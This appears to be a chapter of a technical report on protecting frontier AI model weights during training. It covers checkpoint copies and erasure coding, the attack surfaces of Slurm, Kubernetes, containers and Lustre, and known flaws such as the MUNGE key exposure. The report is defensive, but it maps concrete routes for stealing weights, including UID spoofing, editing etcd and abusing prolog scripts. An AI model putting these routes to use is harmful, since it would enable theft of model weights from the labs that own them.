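The rollout workers and the checkpoints on local drives also exist for speed. Most of the remaining copies exist for convenience. A few daily checkpoints are necessary to undo silent data corruption, but the lab has little need for all sixty, and it doesn't need exported files for evaluation. If it kept seven daily checkpoints and dropped the local checkpoints, the exports and the four-bit version, the total would fall from 100 copies to 36 without slowing normal training.

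### A backup smaller than the original

Lost training state can be recovered from less than a full second copy. Suppose three hosts store the numbers 5, 9 and 3, and a fourth stores their sum, 17. If the second host fails, its number is 17 − 5 − 3 = 9. The sum can restore any one of the three numbers, but takes only a third of the space of a full second copy. For a 14 TB training state, that is 4.7 TB instead of 14.

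This technique is called erasure coding, and the additional data is called parity. Real systems use a bitwise operation (XOR) instead of ordinary addition, so the parity takes up no more space than one original block. More elaborate codes turn k blocks of data into k + m blocks, any k of which are enough to rebuild the data. The data therefore survives the loss of any m blocks, and the extra storage is only m/k of the original size. No method can give the same guarantee with less extra storage, because m lost blocks can contain m blocks' worth of information.

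Wang, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Fault-Tolerant Hybrid-Parallel Training at Scale with Reliable and Efficient In-memory Checkpointing*, built a system called REFT that works this way. Hosts in the same position in different replicas hold identical weights, so REFT treats them as a group. Each host saves its share of the weights to its own memory, along with parity for the other hosts' shares. It doesn't need to receive anything over the network, because its accelerators already have all the weights in question. If W is the size of the weights the group shares and m is the number of hosts in it, the backup data on each host is:

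full second copy: W / m

parity: W / (m(m − 1))

With four hosts, the parity is a third the size of a second copy, as in the example above, and the group can lose any one host. The saving is much smaller if ZeRO has divided the optimizer's data among the replicas, because that data makes up 12 of the 14 bytes per parameter. A host then doesn't have the other hosts' optimizer data and can't compute parity for it, so REFT has each host keep a full second copy of another host's share.

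Parity in memory can greatly reduce how often a run has to write to storage. Wang, Kang and colleagues calculated the effect for a cluster of 3,072 accelerators, requiring a 90 percent chance that the training state survives in the machines' memory until the next stored checkpoint. With REFT, the run had to save to storage only every 16 days instead of every half day. The calculation assumes certain failure rates and that hosts fail independently, and the paper warns that real failure rates could be higher.

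REFT's parity is small, but the system as a whole adds copies. After a failure, REFT restarts the training program, which wipes the accelerators' memory, so the parity has to protect a complete snapshot in host memory. REFT also needs space for the next snapshot while it is being written. In total, it can take up three times the size of the training state in host memory. This improves on simply duplicating the snapshot, but adopting REFT would still increase the number of readable copies, even if a lab's aim was to reduce it.

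Qi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ECCHECK*, use erasure coding to survive more failures with the same amount of memory. An earlier system, *ECRM* (2021), was designed for recommendation models and could tolerate only one failed host. In ECCHECK's basic example, four hosts have one block of data each, d0 to d3. The system rearranges them like this:

| Host | Stores |
|---|---|
| 0 | d0 and d1 |
| 1 | d2 and d3 |
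| 2 | d0 + d2 and d1 + d3 |
| 3 | d0 − d2 and d1 − d3 |

Any two of the four hosts can rebuild all four blocks. Pairs of hosts that copy each other's data, as in *Gemini*, use the same amount of memory but lose data whenever both members of a pair fail. The difference becomes large in a big cluster. Suppose 2,000 hosts form groups of four and each host independently has a 1 percent chance of failing. By Qi and colleagues' formulas, the run can recover from memory 90 percent of the time with pairs and 99.8 percent of the time with erasure coding.

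In the paper's tests on four machines, an ECCHECK save took about 1.6 times as long as copying between pairs of machines, though nearly all of it happened while training continued. It was up to 5.2 times faster than saving to remote storage, but that storage had a total bandwidth of only 5 gigabits per second, far below what a large cluster would have.

With ECCHECK, an intruder who controls any two of the four hosts can get the full data. With pairs, an intruder who controls two hosts at random gets it two times out of three, and otherwise fails because the two hosts are partners that hold the same data. Qi and colleagues mention that codes which leave no block in its original form can offer better security, but they chose a faster kind and put security outside the scope of their work.

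Leto comes closest to the theoretical minimum, because the training state stays in accelerator memory after a crash and needs no separate snapshot. It updates the parity along with the weights, a small chunk at a time, so the two always match. But its parity doesn't protect against the loss of a host. REFT and ECCHECK place their backups on other hosts, but both need a full snapshot. A system that kept only parity on other hosts would have to send it over the network at every step.

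Such a system would help little in the run in the inventory, which already has 14 spare replicas. It would help most in runs that have only one copy of the optimizer's data, the kind for which Xie and colleagues designed PHOENIX. Parity could make the backup that PHOENIX keeps in neighbouring hosts' memory much smaller.

### Do fewer copies mean less risk?

A thief needs only one copy. If a lab keeps the same model in three stores, and each has a 10 percent chance of a successful break-in during the run, the chance of losing the model is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single store. Merging the three would lower the risk even if the remaining store became twice as easy to break into, and in practice it should become harder, because the security team can concentrate on it.

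This calculation assumes that the stores are independent. If all three run the same software, a single flaw may open all of them, and merging them does little against an attacker who knows that flaw. It is therefore more useful to count the places that have different software, administrators or network connections than to count copies. The 100 copies in the inventory are in only four such places: the training hosts, the shared storage, the archive, and the machines for rollouts and evaluation. If the lab deletes all but the newest of the 60 archived checkpoints, an attacker can still steal an almost finished model from the archive. If it deletes that one too, it no longer has to trust the archive's software and staff.

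Against state attackers, RAND recommends shrinking the attack surface until the security team can review, harden and monitor everything that remains, often by hand. A team could realistically do this for one store of weights but not for a dozen. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A single store would make it easier to limit who can reach the stored copies, but the administrators of the 12,000 training hosts could still reach the working copies.

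The main argument against a single store is that an attacker who gets in takes everything. This is a serious objection when the store holds several models. If three models are in separate stores, each with a 10 percent risk of a break-in, the lab loses 0.3 models on average. If all three are in one store with the same risk, the average loss is the same, but a single break-in takes all of them. A store with more models may also attract a more determined attacker. The objection doesn't apply to copies of the same model, since stealing one copy does as much damage as stealing them all. A sensible compromise is one store per model, with separate accounts and administrators for each.

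A single store is also easier to destroy. Thiergart expects sabotage to become more attractive as AI takes over more of AI research, because a lab that loses its model at a critical moment might never catch up. A fire could do the same damage by accident. A lab can guard against both by keeping a full second copy at another site, but this gives thieves a second target.

Erasure coding offers a better arrangement for stored checkpoints. A lab could split a 14 TB checkpoint into two halves, compute 7 TB of parity, and store the three pieces at three sites. Any two pieces are enough to restore the checkpoint, so the lab can lose a whole site. A thief also needs two. If each site has an independent 10 percent chance of a break-in, the risk of theft compares as follows:

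| Arrangement | Total stored | Sites the lab can lose | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 14 TB | 0 | 10% |
| Full copies at two sites | 28 TB | 1 | 19% |
| Three pieces, any two sufficient | 21 TB | 1 | 2.8% |

The 2.8 percent figure holds only if the sites are independent. If they all run the same storage software, or one administrator can log in to all three, the risk goes back up to about 10 percent. Restoring the model also requires bringing the pieces together. The training hosts can do this shard by shard, so that no storage server ever holds the complete checkpoint.

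## What can Slurm or Kubernetes do to weights they never read?

Slurm and Kubernetes can start programs on the hosts that hold the weights, so an attacker who controls the scheduler can probably get the whole model. In the 12,000-host run from the inventory, an intruder who breaks into hosts one at a time needs at least 16, one for each pipeline stage. The scheduler already has an agent on every host and keeps a list of the hosts in the run.

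Root is the administrator account on Linux. A program running as root can normally read every other program's memory and open every file on the machine.

Frontier labs use both kinds of scheduler. Reuters reporters Cherney and Nellis wrote in April 2026 that Meta, Mistral and Anthropic use Slurm for certain tasks, including parts of AI training. An OpenAI spokesperson told them the company uses a method based on Google technology. This is probably Kubernetes, which Google originally developed.

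### How a Slurm job reaches the hosts

An engineer logs in to a shared machine, the login node, and submits a batch file. *Job scheduling on high-performance computing systems* (Poldrack, 2026) shows a typical one, a short script that lists the number of hosts, the memory and the maximum running time the job needs, followed by the commands to run.

The request goes to the controller, a program that runs on its own machine. It keeps the queue, monitors the hosts and assigns them to the job when enough are free. On each host, a permanent background program called the node daemon runs the lab's start scripts. It then creates a step daemon, which launches the training program under the engineer's account and supervises it until it exits. The node daemon then runs cleanup scripts.

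The *Quick Start Administrator Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, recommends running most of these programs under ordinary accounts. But the node daemon has to run as root because it starts and stops jobs for different users.

| Part of Slurm | Where it runs | Account | What an attacker gains by controlling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller (slurmctld) | Its own machine | Ordinary | The ability to start jobs on every host |
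| Node daemon (slurmd) | Every training host | Root | Everything on that host |
| Step daemon (slurmstepd) | Every training host | Root, but the training program runs as the user | The memory of the job it supervises |
| Start and end scripts | Mostly the training hosts | Normally root | Everything on each host that runs them |
| Accounting daemon (slurmdbd) and its database | Separate machines | Ordinary | Job records and usage limits |
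| MUNGE, the credential service | Every machine in the cluster | Ordinary | The ability to pose as any user |

Running the controller under an ordinary account protects the machine it runs on but does little to protect the training hosts. The controller signs a credential to start part of a job, and the node daemons accept the order because of that signature. Someone who takes over the controller can therefore use the node daemons' root privileges without having root themselves.

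The attacker may not need root. If the training team's account can read checkpoints in shared storage, as it must when the run restarts from them, a job under that account on a single idle host can copy the latest checkpoint. The accelerators keep training, and the theft looks like an engineer testing a model. This is another reason to remove the training hosts' permission to read from storage once a run can recover from its replicas.

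### Root code that is easy to overlook

Much of Slurm consists of plugins, which add functions such as detecting GPUs, measuring energy use or recording network traffic. A plugin runs inside the program that loads it and has the same rights, so a GPU-detection plugin in the node daemon runs as root, as does any outside library it calls. SchedMD lists about twenty optional components that need such libraries, and Slurm's build process includes many of them only if it finds the library on the build machine. A lab can therefore leave out such a plugin by not installing its library there. If the build machine has many development tools installed, the build may include far more components than the lab intended.

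Start and end scripts are even easier to overlook because they are often just a few lines long. According to SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide*, the ones on the training hosts normally run as root, and they run outside the restrictions that limit a job to its own GPUs. By default, a start script runs only when a host begins its first piece of work for a job, but the end script runs on every host assigned to the job. By then the training program has ended, but the host's drive may still contain the latest checkpoint.

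The people who can edit these scripts may not think of themselves as controlling the model. The cloud provider TensorWave gives customers two directories for their own scripts. Its *Custom Prolog and Epilog scripts* says that they run as root and warns that a buggy one can bring down an entire cluster. A malicious one could read the memory of every host, and would attract less attention because nothing would break. A lab should review changes to these scripts as strictly as changes to the training program.

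### One key for the whole cluster

By default, Slurm authenticates requests with MUNGE, a small service that issues credentials proving which user made each request. Every machine in the cluster has the same secret MUNGE key, and any program that has the key can create a valid credential in anyone's name. SchedMD warns that people with root access to a machine they submit jobs from could read the key and run jobs as root on the cluster.

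The training hosts have this key too, which weakens the protection that comes from splitting the model. An intruder with root on one host would otherwise get a sixteenth of the weights, but can use the key to send the controller requests in the name of root or the training team, and may reach the other fifteen stages that way. A lab that uses Slurm should have network rules that block job submissions from training hosts.

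On 10 February 2026, the MUNGE project disclosed a flaw that exposed the key to people without root. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-25506 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, it affects versions 0.5 to 0.5.17; version 0.5.18 fixes it. Someone who can already run a program on the machine could obtain key material from the service's memory, then pose as any user, including root, to every service that relies on MUNGE.

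Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-25506* (2026) rates the attack as difficult but requiring few privileges. The attacker needs local access, which is less of a barrier on a university cluster than on a dedicated training cluster, where few people have accounts. However, a compromised monitoring program running under an ordinary account also has local access. The flaw would be very useful to a state that has spent months getting a first foothold, because it turns a minor account on one machine into control of all 12,000.

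Ubuntu had to fix packages in releases going back to 2014, so the flaw had been in widely installed security software for more than eleven years before it was disclosed. This doesn't show whether an attacker found it earlier, but it makes RAND's assumption that top-level states hold a stock of undisclosed flaws seem reasonable.

Installing the new version doesn't invalidate a key that has already been stolen, so OSG (2026), a US consortium that pools computing for research, advised its members to generate new keys as well. This means stopping MUNGE on the whole cluster, which disrupts running jobs that need to authenticate. A lab in the middle of a long run should still change its keys without waiting, because even if training stops for an hour, the lab loses less than 0.1 percent of a 60-day run.

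Since version 23.11, Slurm has also had a built-in replacement for MUNGE. A lab that switches to it no longer has to trust the MUNGE program. But the replacement also uses a key that all Slurm programs share, so an attacker who steals that key can still get into the whole cluster.

### How Kubernetes runs the same job

Kubernetes starts programs in containers. It groups containers that must run on the same host into a pod, so a training job on 12,000 hosts typically has 12,000 pods. An engineer sends a description of the pods to the API server, which checks the engineer's permissions and stores the description in a database called etcd. The Kubernetes scheduler, a separate program, then assigns each pod to a host.

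On the host, an agent called the kubelet carries out the assignment. A storage plugin attaches the disks or shared folders the pod needs, and a network plugin connects the pod to the others. A device plugin provides the GPUs. SentinelOne's *GPU Device Plugins* describes how this plugin reports the host's GPU count to the kubelet in advance, and how the kubelet calls it when a pod requests a GPU. The container runtime then starts the training program.

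Kubernetes keeps comparing what is running with the description in etcd and corrects any difference. If a pod fails, a program called a controller creates another. Operators are additional controllers that each manage a particular kind of software. NVIDIA's GPU Operator, for example, installs GPU drivers, configures the container runtime and deploys the device plugin on each host.

| Part of Kubernetes | Where it runs | Privileges |
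|---|---|---|
| API server | Control machines | Can have any host start any pod |
| etcd | Control machines | Write access amounts to control of every host |
| Scheduler and controllers | Control machines | Choose hosts and create or replace pods |
| Kubelet and container runtime | Every host | Root, unless the lab uses the new rootless mode |
| Storage and network plugins | Every host | Normally privileged, because they attach disks and change network settings |
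| Device plugin | Every GPU host | Privileged |
| GPU Operator | Control machines, with helper pods on every GPU host | Helper pods install drivers in the operating system |

The Kubernetes documentation equates access to etcd with root permission in the cluster. This is because Kubernetes changes what is running to match the descriptions stored in etcd. If an attacker edits the training pod's description to use another container image, Kubernetes will eventually replace the real training program with the attacker's version, and the attacker never has to log in to a training host.

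Device plugins are another indirect route. According to Kubernetes' *Device Plugins* documentation, they must run with privileged access to the host and can add devices, folders and environment variables to a container before it starts. A malicious plugin could therefore give an unrelated pod access to the accelerators or to a folder with checkpoints.

### The right to start a pod

Several Kubernetes permissions allow much more than their names suggest. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that anyone who can create pods in a namespace, a named section of the cluster, can also use most of what is in it, including passwords and keys, storage volumes, and the access rights of every service account there. If a lab puts its training job and a small data-processing tool in one namespace, someone allowed to start pods for the tool can also start one that attaches the checkpoint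 volume.

A user who can create privileged pods can take over the host. So can a user who can define storage volumes freely, because a volume can be a folder on the host, including the one that contains the operating system. Kubernetes can reject such pods through its Pod Security Standards, but only if the cluster's administrators enforce the stricter ones.

In Kubernetes, "get" permission on a resource called nodes/proxy lets its holder run commands in every pod on the hosts it covers, and these commands bypass the Kubernetes audit log. Monitoring tools often ask for this permission, which looks as if it only allows reading information about hosts. The Kubernetes project strengthened the warning in its documentation in January 2026. A command inside the training pod can normally read the weights, so a lab should treat granting this permission as equivalent to handing over a copy of the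 model.

Powerful credentials also tend to be spread across the cluster. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined popular Kubernetes platforms and network plugins and found that most ran system pods with powerful credentials on every host. An attacker who breaks out of one container can take these credentials and use them to move to other hosts. Some vendors may have tightened their defaults since, but a lab can easily check its own cluster by listing the permissions of the pods that run on every host.

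In Kubernetes 1.37, from September 2026, the kubelet, the container runtime and the network plugins can run under an ordinary account instead of root (Kubernetes, 2026). The feature began as an experiment in 2018 and is now in beta. It limits the damage a flaw in the kubelet can do to the rest of the host. It protects the weights much less, because the kubelet still starts the training pod and can run commands inside it. It may also be hard to use on GPU hosts, because they require privileged device plugins.

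### Breaking out of a container or a virtual machine

An attacker who can't control the scheduler may still get a program onto a training host, for instance by tampering with a monitoring tool that runs there in its own container. Containers on the same host share one Linux kernel, so the weights' safety depends on that kernel and on the software that sets up the containers, both of which have had serious flaws.

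In July 2025, NVIDIA fixed a flaw (CVE-2025-23266) in its Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. A malicious container image could exploit the flaw to run code as root on the host. Many clusters that run GPU jobs in containers have this toolkit on every GPU host, so the flaw was on the same machines that hold the weights during training.

Another flaw, called Copy Fail, was in the kernel itself and came from a change made in 2017. According to E2B's *not affected by copy fail heres why*, an ordinary program in one container could become root and affect every other container on the host. The attack left the files on disk unchanged, so examining only the disk would not have revealed it. E2B sells an alternative to shared-kernel containers and has an interest in making them look bad, but it is right that a container doesn't protect against a flaw in the kernel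 it shares.

Virtual machines offer stronger separation because each has its own kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compared five products for running untrusted code, looking at how much of the host each exposes, its record of flaws and how quickly it gets patches. Architecture differed clearly between containers, small virtual machines and an intermediate type that handles many kernel requests in a separate program, but not between products of the same type. A lab's choice of isolation type therefore matters more than its choice of product.

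But virtual machines still depend on the host's kernel for some of their work, such as sending network traffic. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports a flaw in that part of Linux, disclosed in October 2026, that let a program inside a virtual machine read pieces of the host's memory. The security researcher Paulos Yibelo demonstrated this on the live systems of Vercel, a cloud company that had offered rewards for breaking its sandboxes.

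Yibelo could also crash the host and take full control of it on his own machines, which were set up like Vercel's, but he did not show either on a live system. The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, and there is no sign that anyone has used it in a real attack. The fix adds a missing check at five places in the networking code.

The leak returned about 32 bytes per network packet. Even if an attacker could choose what to read, copying the 125 GB of weights that pass through one training host would take about four billion packets. But a 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes long, so even a slow leak could expose a key if the host's memory contains one.

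A host that runs only the training job has no guest virtual machines, so PwnEscape wouldn't directly expose it. The risk is higher in reinforcement learning, where the environments run untrusted code. A lab should keep those environments off any host that has weights, even if each environment has its own virtual machine. Vercel also used separate virtual machines, and Yibelo's company found no mistakes in how Vercel had configured them.

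Yibelo mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model that never got through the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network, to reason about the kernel. He directed the work and checked the results on real systems. The case supports the view that skilled attackers can now search much more of a large codebase, even with a model that is no longer the best.

### How much code there is

Slurm has hundreds of thousands of lines of source code, mostly in C, where a mistake in handling memory can leak secrets or give an attacker control. The MUNGE flaw was a mistake of this kind. Kubernetes has a few million lines, including bundled libraries. Most of it is in Go, which prevents many memory errors but not mistakes in checking permissions. The Linux kernel passed 40 million lines in early 2025.

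These rough sizes of whole projects are a poor measure of what a lab has to trust. Most of the kernel is drivers and features that a given host never loads, and a lab can build Slurm without many of its plugins. The Kubernetes figure is too low in one respect, because it leaves out etcd, the container runtime and most plugins, which are separate projects. For a meaningful number, a lab should count only the code it installs, with separate totals for the code that runs as root on training hosts and the code that sends it commands.

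### Slurm on top of Kubernetes

Some organisations run both systems. Researchers often prefer Slurm because they have years of job scripts for it, while infrastructure teams prefer Kubernetes for its tools for monitoring and updating machines. Slinky, an open-source project from SchedMD, runs Slurm inside Kubernetes. Microsoft's *Run Slurm on Kubernetes with Slinky*, published in November 2026, describes how Kubernetes places and maintains the pods that contain Slurm's programs, and Slurm allocates the resources of those pods to jobs.

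When Slurm's node daemon runs in a Kubernetes worker pod, Slurm jobs run inside that pod rather than in pods of their own, so Kubernetes' usual tools show one long-lived pod. A security team that wants to know which programs ran on which host has to combine the records of both systems.

NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm* reports that the company uses Slinky to train large language models every day, including on clusters with over 8,000 GPUs. GPUs communicated as fast as they did with Slurm alone. When Kubernetes finds a faulty host, Slurm automatically stops sending work there. Engineers can also update the software on hundreds of workers without shutting down the whole cluster.

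An attacker can also use these features. Someone who controls Kubernetes can replace the image that contains Slurm's node daemon, and the update system will distribute the replacement. Slinky also passes configuration changes from Kubernetes to the Slurm controller and on to the workers. CoreWeave, a cloud company with its own version of Slurm on Kubernetes, keeps the start and end scripts in Kubernetes, according to its *Overview of Slurm Prolog and Epilog scripts in SUNK*. Changes to these scripts reach all Slurm hosts in the cluster, so an attacker who can edit one Kubernetes object in such a system can get a script to run on every host.

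Microsoft's installation also needs several extra components, including a service that manages certificates, the Slurm operator and a web interface for Slurm. The table counts the main components in each setup and applies the illustrative assumption from the first section, a 5 percent chance that any one component has a flaw the attacker can use:

| Setup | Main components | Number | Chance of at least one usable flaw |
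|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm alone | Controller, node daemon, step daemon, MUNGE | 4 | 19% |
| Kubernetes alone | API server, etcd, scheduler, controller manager, kubelet, container runtime, network, storage and device plugins, GPU Operator | 10 | 40% |
| Slinky | All ten Kubernetes components, plus Slurm's controller, node daemon, step daemon and web interface, the Slurm operator and the certificate manager | 16 | 56% |

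The comparison makes Slurm look better than it is, because Slurm doesn't install drivers or container software. A lab that uses Slurm alone needs other tools to do that, and they also have root access. On the other hand, Slinky uses Slurm's built-in authentication, so it doesn't need MUNGE and avoids the February flaw. The combination of Slurm and Kubernetes still has the largest trusted code base of the three. Microsoft recommends it for teams that already operate Kubernetes and want to run Slurm jobs alongside other services. A cluster that exists only for one training run has no other services, so the lab would be adding Kubernetes mainly for convenience.

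NVIDIA announced in December 2025 that it had acquired SchedMD, and promised to keep Slurm open-source and usable with other companies' hardware. Some of the people Cherney and Nellis interviewed were worried about the acquisition, and everyone who was worried had used or developed systems with chips from other makers.

The change affects the security of the weights less than one might expect. Labs with NVIDIA accelerators don't have to trust an additional organisation, because they already have to trust NVIDIA's drivers, which handle the weights directly. But an attacker who gets into NVIDIA's development systems could now tamper with both the driver and the scheduler. Because Slurm is open source, a lab can at least review the code and build its own copy.

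### What one long run needs

SchedMD's *Slinky KubeConEurope2025* (2025) distinguishes Slurm's two roles. As a scheduler, it decides which jobs run where and in what order. As a resource manager, it tracks the state of the hosts and launches jobs on them. A single run on dedicated machines needs the resource manager but barely needs the scheduler, because there is only one job and it gets all the machines.

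Many of Slurm's functions settle competition between users. Poldrack describes how people in his laboratory used to overload their shared computers by running too many jobs at once. On a large shared system, Slurm puts jobs in a queue and gives each user a fair-share score between 0 and 1, which falls when that user has recently used a lot of computing time. Backfill lets small jobs run in gaps, provided they don't delay larger ones. Preemption, which SchedMD's *slurm-operator* lists among its functions, stops less important jobs to make room for urgent ones.

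| Function | Does one run on dedicated machines need it? |
|---|---|
| Starting the training program on each host and telling it its position | Yes |
| Detecting failed hosts and bringing in spares | Yes |
| Stopping the run and cleaning up | Yes |
| Choosing hosts that are close together in the network | At the start, and when replacing a host |
| Queues, priorities and fair-share scores | No |
| Backfill, preemption and time-sharing | No |
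| Accounting database | No |
| Login nodes and a web interface for many users | No, a single tightly controlled machine is enough |
| Automatic changes in cluster size | No |
| Keeping different users' jobs apart on one host | No |

A lab can get fairly close to this list with Slurm's settings. The accounting database is optional, and SchedMD advises new users to leave it out until the basic system works. Slurm can start jobs in order of arrival and runs without the web interface. The Kubernetes documentation describes the cloud connection and the program that manages network rules for services as optional, and lists the web dashboard and central logging as add-ons. Kubernetes still needs the API server, etcd and the kubelet, which are the parts with the most power over the hosts.

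Login nodes are probably the most valuable thing to remove. People with ordinary accounts, browsers and stolen laptops reach the cluster through them, and exploiting the MUNGE flaw required that kind of access. A 60-day run needs only a few people who can start, stop and repair it, rather than a hundred who can submit jobs, with a second person approving any change to the program it runs.

The lab has to keep the scheduler running during training because a very large run needs a replacement host about 80 times a day, and waiting for a person each time would be slow. If a Slurm controller restarts without its saved state, it cancels all running jobs, so an attacker who only wants to sabotage the run could delete that state, a small file that contains no weights.

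Removing the unnecessary functions also doesn't make the remaining ones less powerful. A program that can start the training job on 12,000 hosts can normally start other programs there too. Hardware isolation is meant to prevent the launcher from accessing the training program's memory, and a lab could restrict the hosts to starting one approved program. Without such measures, even a very small launcher needs the same protection as the weights.

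A spare host receives part of the model as soon as it replaces a failed host. If the scheduler has used backfill to keep the spare busy, it may already have run experimental code from dozens of people. Leaving the spares idle avoids this, but labs will object because they rarely have only one job and their researchers want to run experiments. If 2 percent of the 12,000 hosts are spares, 240 hosts with 1,920 accelerators would sit idle. A lab that considers this too wasteful could reserve the spares for jobs from the same small team, or erase and restart each one from a trusted image before it joins the run.

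## How far must the storage system and the checkpoint loader be trusted?

If a lab saves unencrypted checkpoints, it has to trust the storage system as much as the training hosts, because the storage servers hold complete copies of the model. Some storage systems also put a large amount of code into the operating system of every training host. The checkpoint loader, the program that reads a saved file back into memory, can expose the training hosts to attack from storage. Some checkpoint formats can contain instructions as well as numbers, so a person who alters a stored file may be able to run code on the hosts that load it.

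### How Lustre stores a checkpoint

A distributed file system makes the drives of many servers appear as a single disk. Lustre is the usual choice for supercomputers. Lustre Wiki's *Lustre Upstreaming to Linux Kernel* reports that about 70 percent of the 500 fastest systems use it, and lists NVIDIA, xAI and Anthropic among the organisations that use it for language models.

Lustre keeps a file's name, permissions and layout on a metadata server and its contents on data servers. The layout records where each part of the file is. Lustre Wiki's *Lustre Architecture for Admins* explains how the servers work together. When a training program saves a shard, the Lustre client on its host asks the metadata server to create a file. The metadata server picks one or more storage targets, each a drive or group of drives attached to a data server, and returns the layout. The client then sends the contents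 directly to the data servers. To read the file later, the client gets the layout again and fetches the contents directly from the data servers.

The metadata server belongs to the control plane because it never handles the weights. But it controls who may open each file, so an attacker who takes it over can open any checkpoint.

Lustre can stripe a file across several targets in chunks of 4 MiB, but by default it puts each file on a single target. Striping makes little difference for a sharded checkpoint, because the shards are already spread across the servers. In the 12,000-host run from the inventory, the replica that saves has 6,400 accelerators, and each writes a shard of about 2.2 GB. If the storage system has 50 data servers, each server gets about 2 percent of the checkpoint, which is not enough to run the model.

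By contrast, if someone exports the 16-bit weights as a single 2 TB file and leaves the default striping setting unchanged, the whole model ends up on one storage target, which typically has room for 24 to 48 TB. An intruder then needs to break into only one data server. Striping the file over all 50 servers is faster and safer, though a single flaw may give an intruder access to all of them.

### What each system runs on the training host

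The Lustre client runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can access everything on the host. A flaw in the client can therefore expose the training program's memory as well as the files. The server software also runs in the kernel, according to *Lustre Upstreaming* (Day and Simmons, 2025). Lustre's developers considered using FUSE for the client instead, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program provide a file system, but rejected it as too slow.

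Object storage needs no special kernel code on the training host. A library inside the training program sends each file over a web connection to a service such as Amazon's S3. Labs can also run their own service with software such as Ceph, which *On Fault Tolerance of Data Storage Systems* (2025) describes as offering object, disk and file services on the same data servers. Object requests to Ceph go through a gateway, which receives the readable data and distributes it. An attacker who controls a gateway can copy everything that passes through it, whereas a Lustre data server receives only its own share. Object storage may therefore concentrate the weights in fewer machines.

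DAOS, the main storage system of the Aurora supercomputer, runs both its client and server software outside the kernel. The training program loads a library that exchanges data directly with the servers over the fast network.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek built 3FS for its own training clusters. *Fire-Flyer File System (3FS)* (Yang and Li, 2025) lists the system's components as a client, a metadata service, a storage service and a cluster manager. According to JuiceFS, which makes a competing file system, 3FS keeps its metadata in an existing database, FoundationDB, and programs can access their files through FUSE or a faster method. In the faster method, the training program shares memory with the 3FS client, which avoids much of the copying that makes FUSE slow.

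DeepSeek's figures weaken the case for a kernel client. With 180 nodes, 3FS read training data at 6.6 TiB per second. Yang and Li also give an estimate, derived from the reading speed, of 1.63 TiB per second for writing checkpoints, which would save a 14 TB training state in about eight seconds. The estimate is less reliable than the reading figure, but most labs could save far more slowly without losing much training time.

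Meta stored Llama 3's checkpoints in Tectonic, its own storage system. Its 2024 paper on the model describes 240 petabytes of storage on 7,500 servers, with a sustained throughput of 2 TB per second and a peak of 7 TB per second. Tectonic's client is a user-space library, and Meta's GPU hosts accessed Tectonic through FUSE.

| System | Storage code on the training host | Other machines that see readable weights |
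|---|---|---|
| Lustre | A client inside the kernel | Data servers |
| Object storage | A library in the training program | Gateways and often the data servers |
| DAOS | A library in the training program and a small background program | Data servers |
| 3FS | A client outside the kernel, plus Linux's own FUSE code | Data servers |
| Tectonic | A client library, plus FUSE on Meta's GPU hosts | Data servers |

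Moving the client out of the kernel makes it harder to take over the whole host through a flaw in the storage software, but a flawed client can still leak the weights it handles.

### When the servers accept the host's word

A permission check is only useful if the server can identify the user making the request. In an ordinary Lustre installation, the server relies on the client machine for the user's identity. Gouge (2015), in *Integrating Lustre with User Security Administration*, explains that users log in only on the client machines. When a program opens a file, the client sends the user's account number and group number to the metadata server, which compares them with the file's permissions.

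Suppose the training team's account has user ID 2001. An intruder with root on any host that can mount the file system, even one unrelated to the run, can switch to that account without a password. The host then sends 2001 to the metadata server as the user ID, and the server opens the checkpoint.

Lustre has settings that limit this, but an intruder with root access can get around several of them. AWS's *Lustre root squash* describes an option that replaces root's account number with that of a less privileged user. This keeps root from reading everything directly, but an intruder can switch to the training team's account first. *Introducing the Lustre File System* mentions that servers by default accept TCP connections only from privileged ports, which on Linux root can use but ordinary programs normally can't. The metadata server can also look up a user's groups itself instead of accepting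 the client's list, but this doesn't help if the account number is false.

Nodemap, a more useful feature, applies different rules to different groups of machines. An administrator can limit a group to one directory, translate its account numbers or refuse it access. *Lustre Nodemap Update* (Vef, 2025) describes a "trusted" setting that accepts the client's account numbers unchanged and an "admin" setting that leaves root as root. Both are meant for servers and administrative machines, so a lab should switch them off for training hosts.

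Nodemap identifies machines by their network addresses, which an intruder may be able to fake. Buisson (2024), in *Lustre Nodemap Update*, recommends verifying machines with Kerberos, a widely used login system, or with shared secret keys. The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026) still describes strong authentication as optional and lists its absence among Lustre's remaining problems. It also warns that when containers share a host, only Kubernetes and the container software keep their files apart. An attacker who breaks out of one container can then reach the host's whole Lustre directory.

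Operators leave authentication off partly for speed. Wang (2026), in *Managed Lustre*, writes that Kerberos greatly slows transfers by encrypting every packet, while the fastest modes have no authentication. Wang proposes checking a token from an outside identity service once, when the client connects. The servers would then tie that connection to a project and refuse access to any other project's files, whatever account number the host reports. The developers expect to include this in version 2.18.

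Wang's design would stop someone with root on an unrelated host from reading the checkpoints. It protects less against an intruder on a training host, because that host's project contains the checkpoints. Later messages are unsigned, so the design also assumes that nobody can take over an open connection.

Object stores usually handle identity better. The client signs each request with a secret key, and the server identifies the account from the signature. An intruder with root on the host can steal the key, but gets only that key's rights. A lab can therefore give the training hosts a key that can add new checkpoints but can't read, replace or delete old ones. This enforces the rule that training hosts write to storage but don't read from it, which is possible because they can recover from replicas.

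Lustre makes the same rule harder to enforce, because a file's owner can normally change its permissions and make it readable again. An administrator could use nodemap to map every account on the training hosts to one account that can't change permissions. But Lustre's data servers normally leave permission checks to the metadata server, so an attacker with a modified client might get around this restriction by requesting data directly from the data servers.

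The other systems lie between these two. In DAOS, a background program on the host identifies the user and signs a statement of that identity for the servers, so an intruder with root can probably obtain a false one. In Tectonic, according to Meta's 2021 paper, each layer of the system checks tokens that specify exactly which data a client may access.

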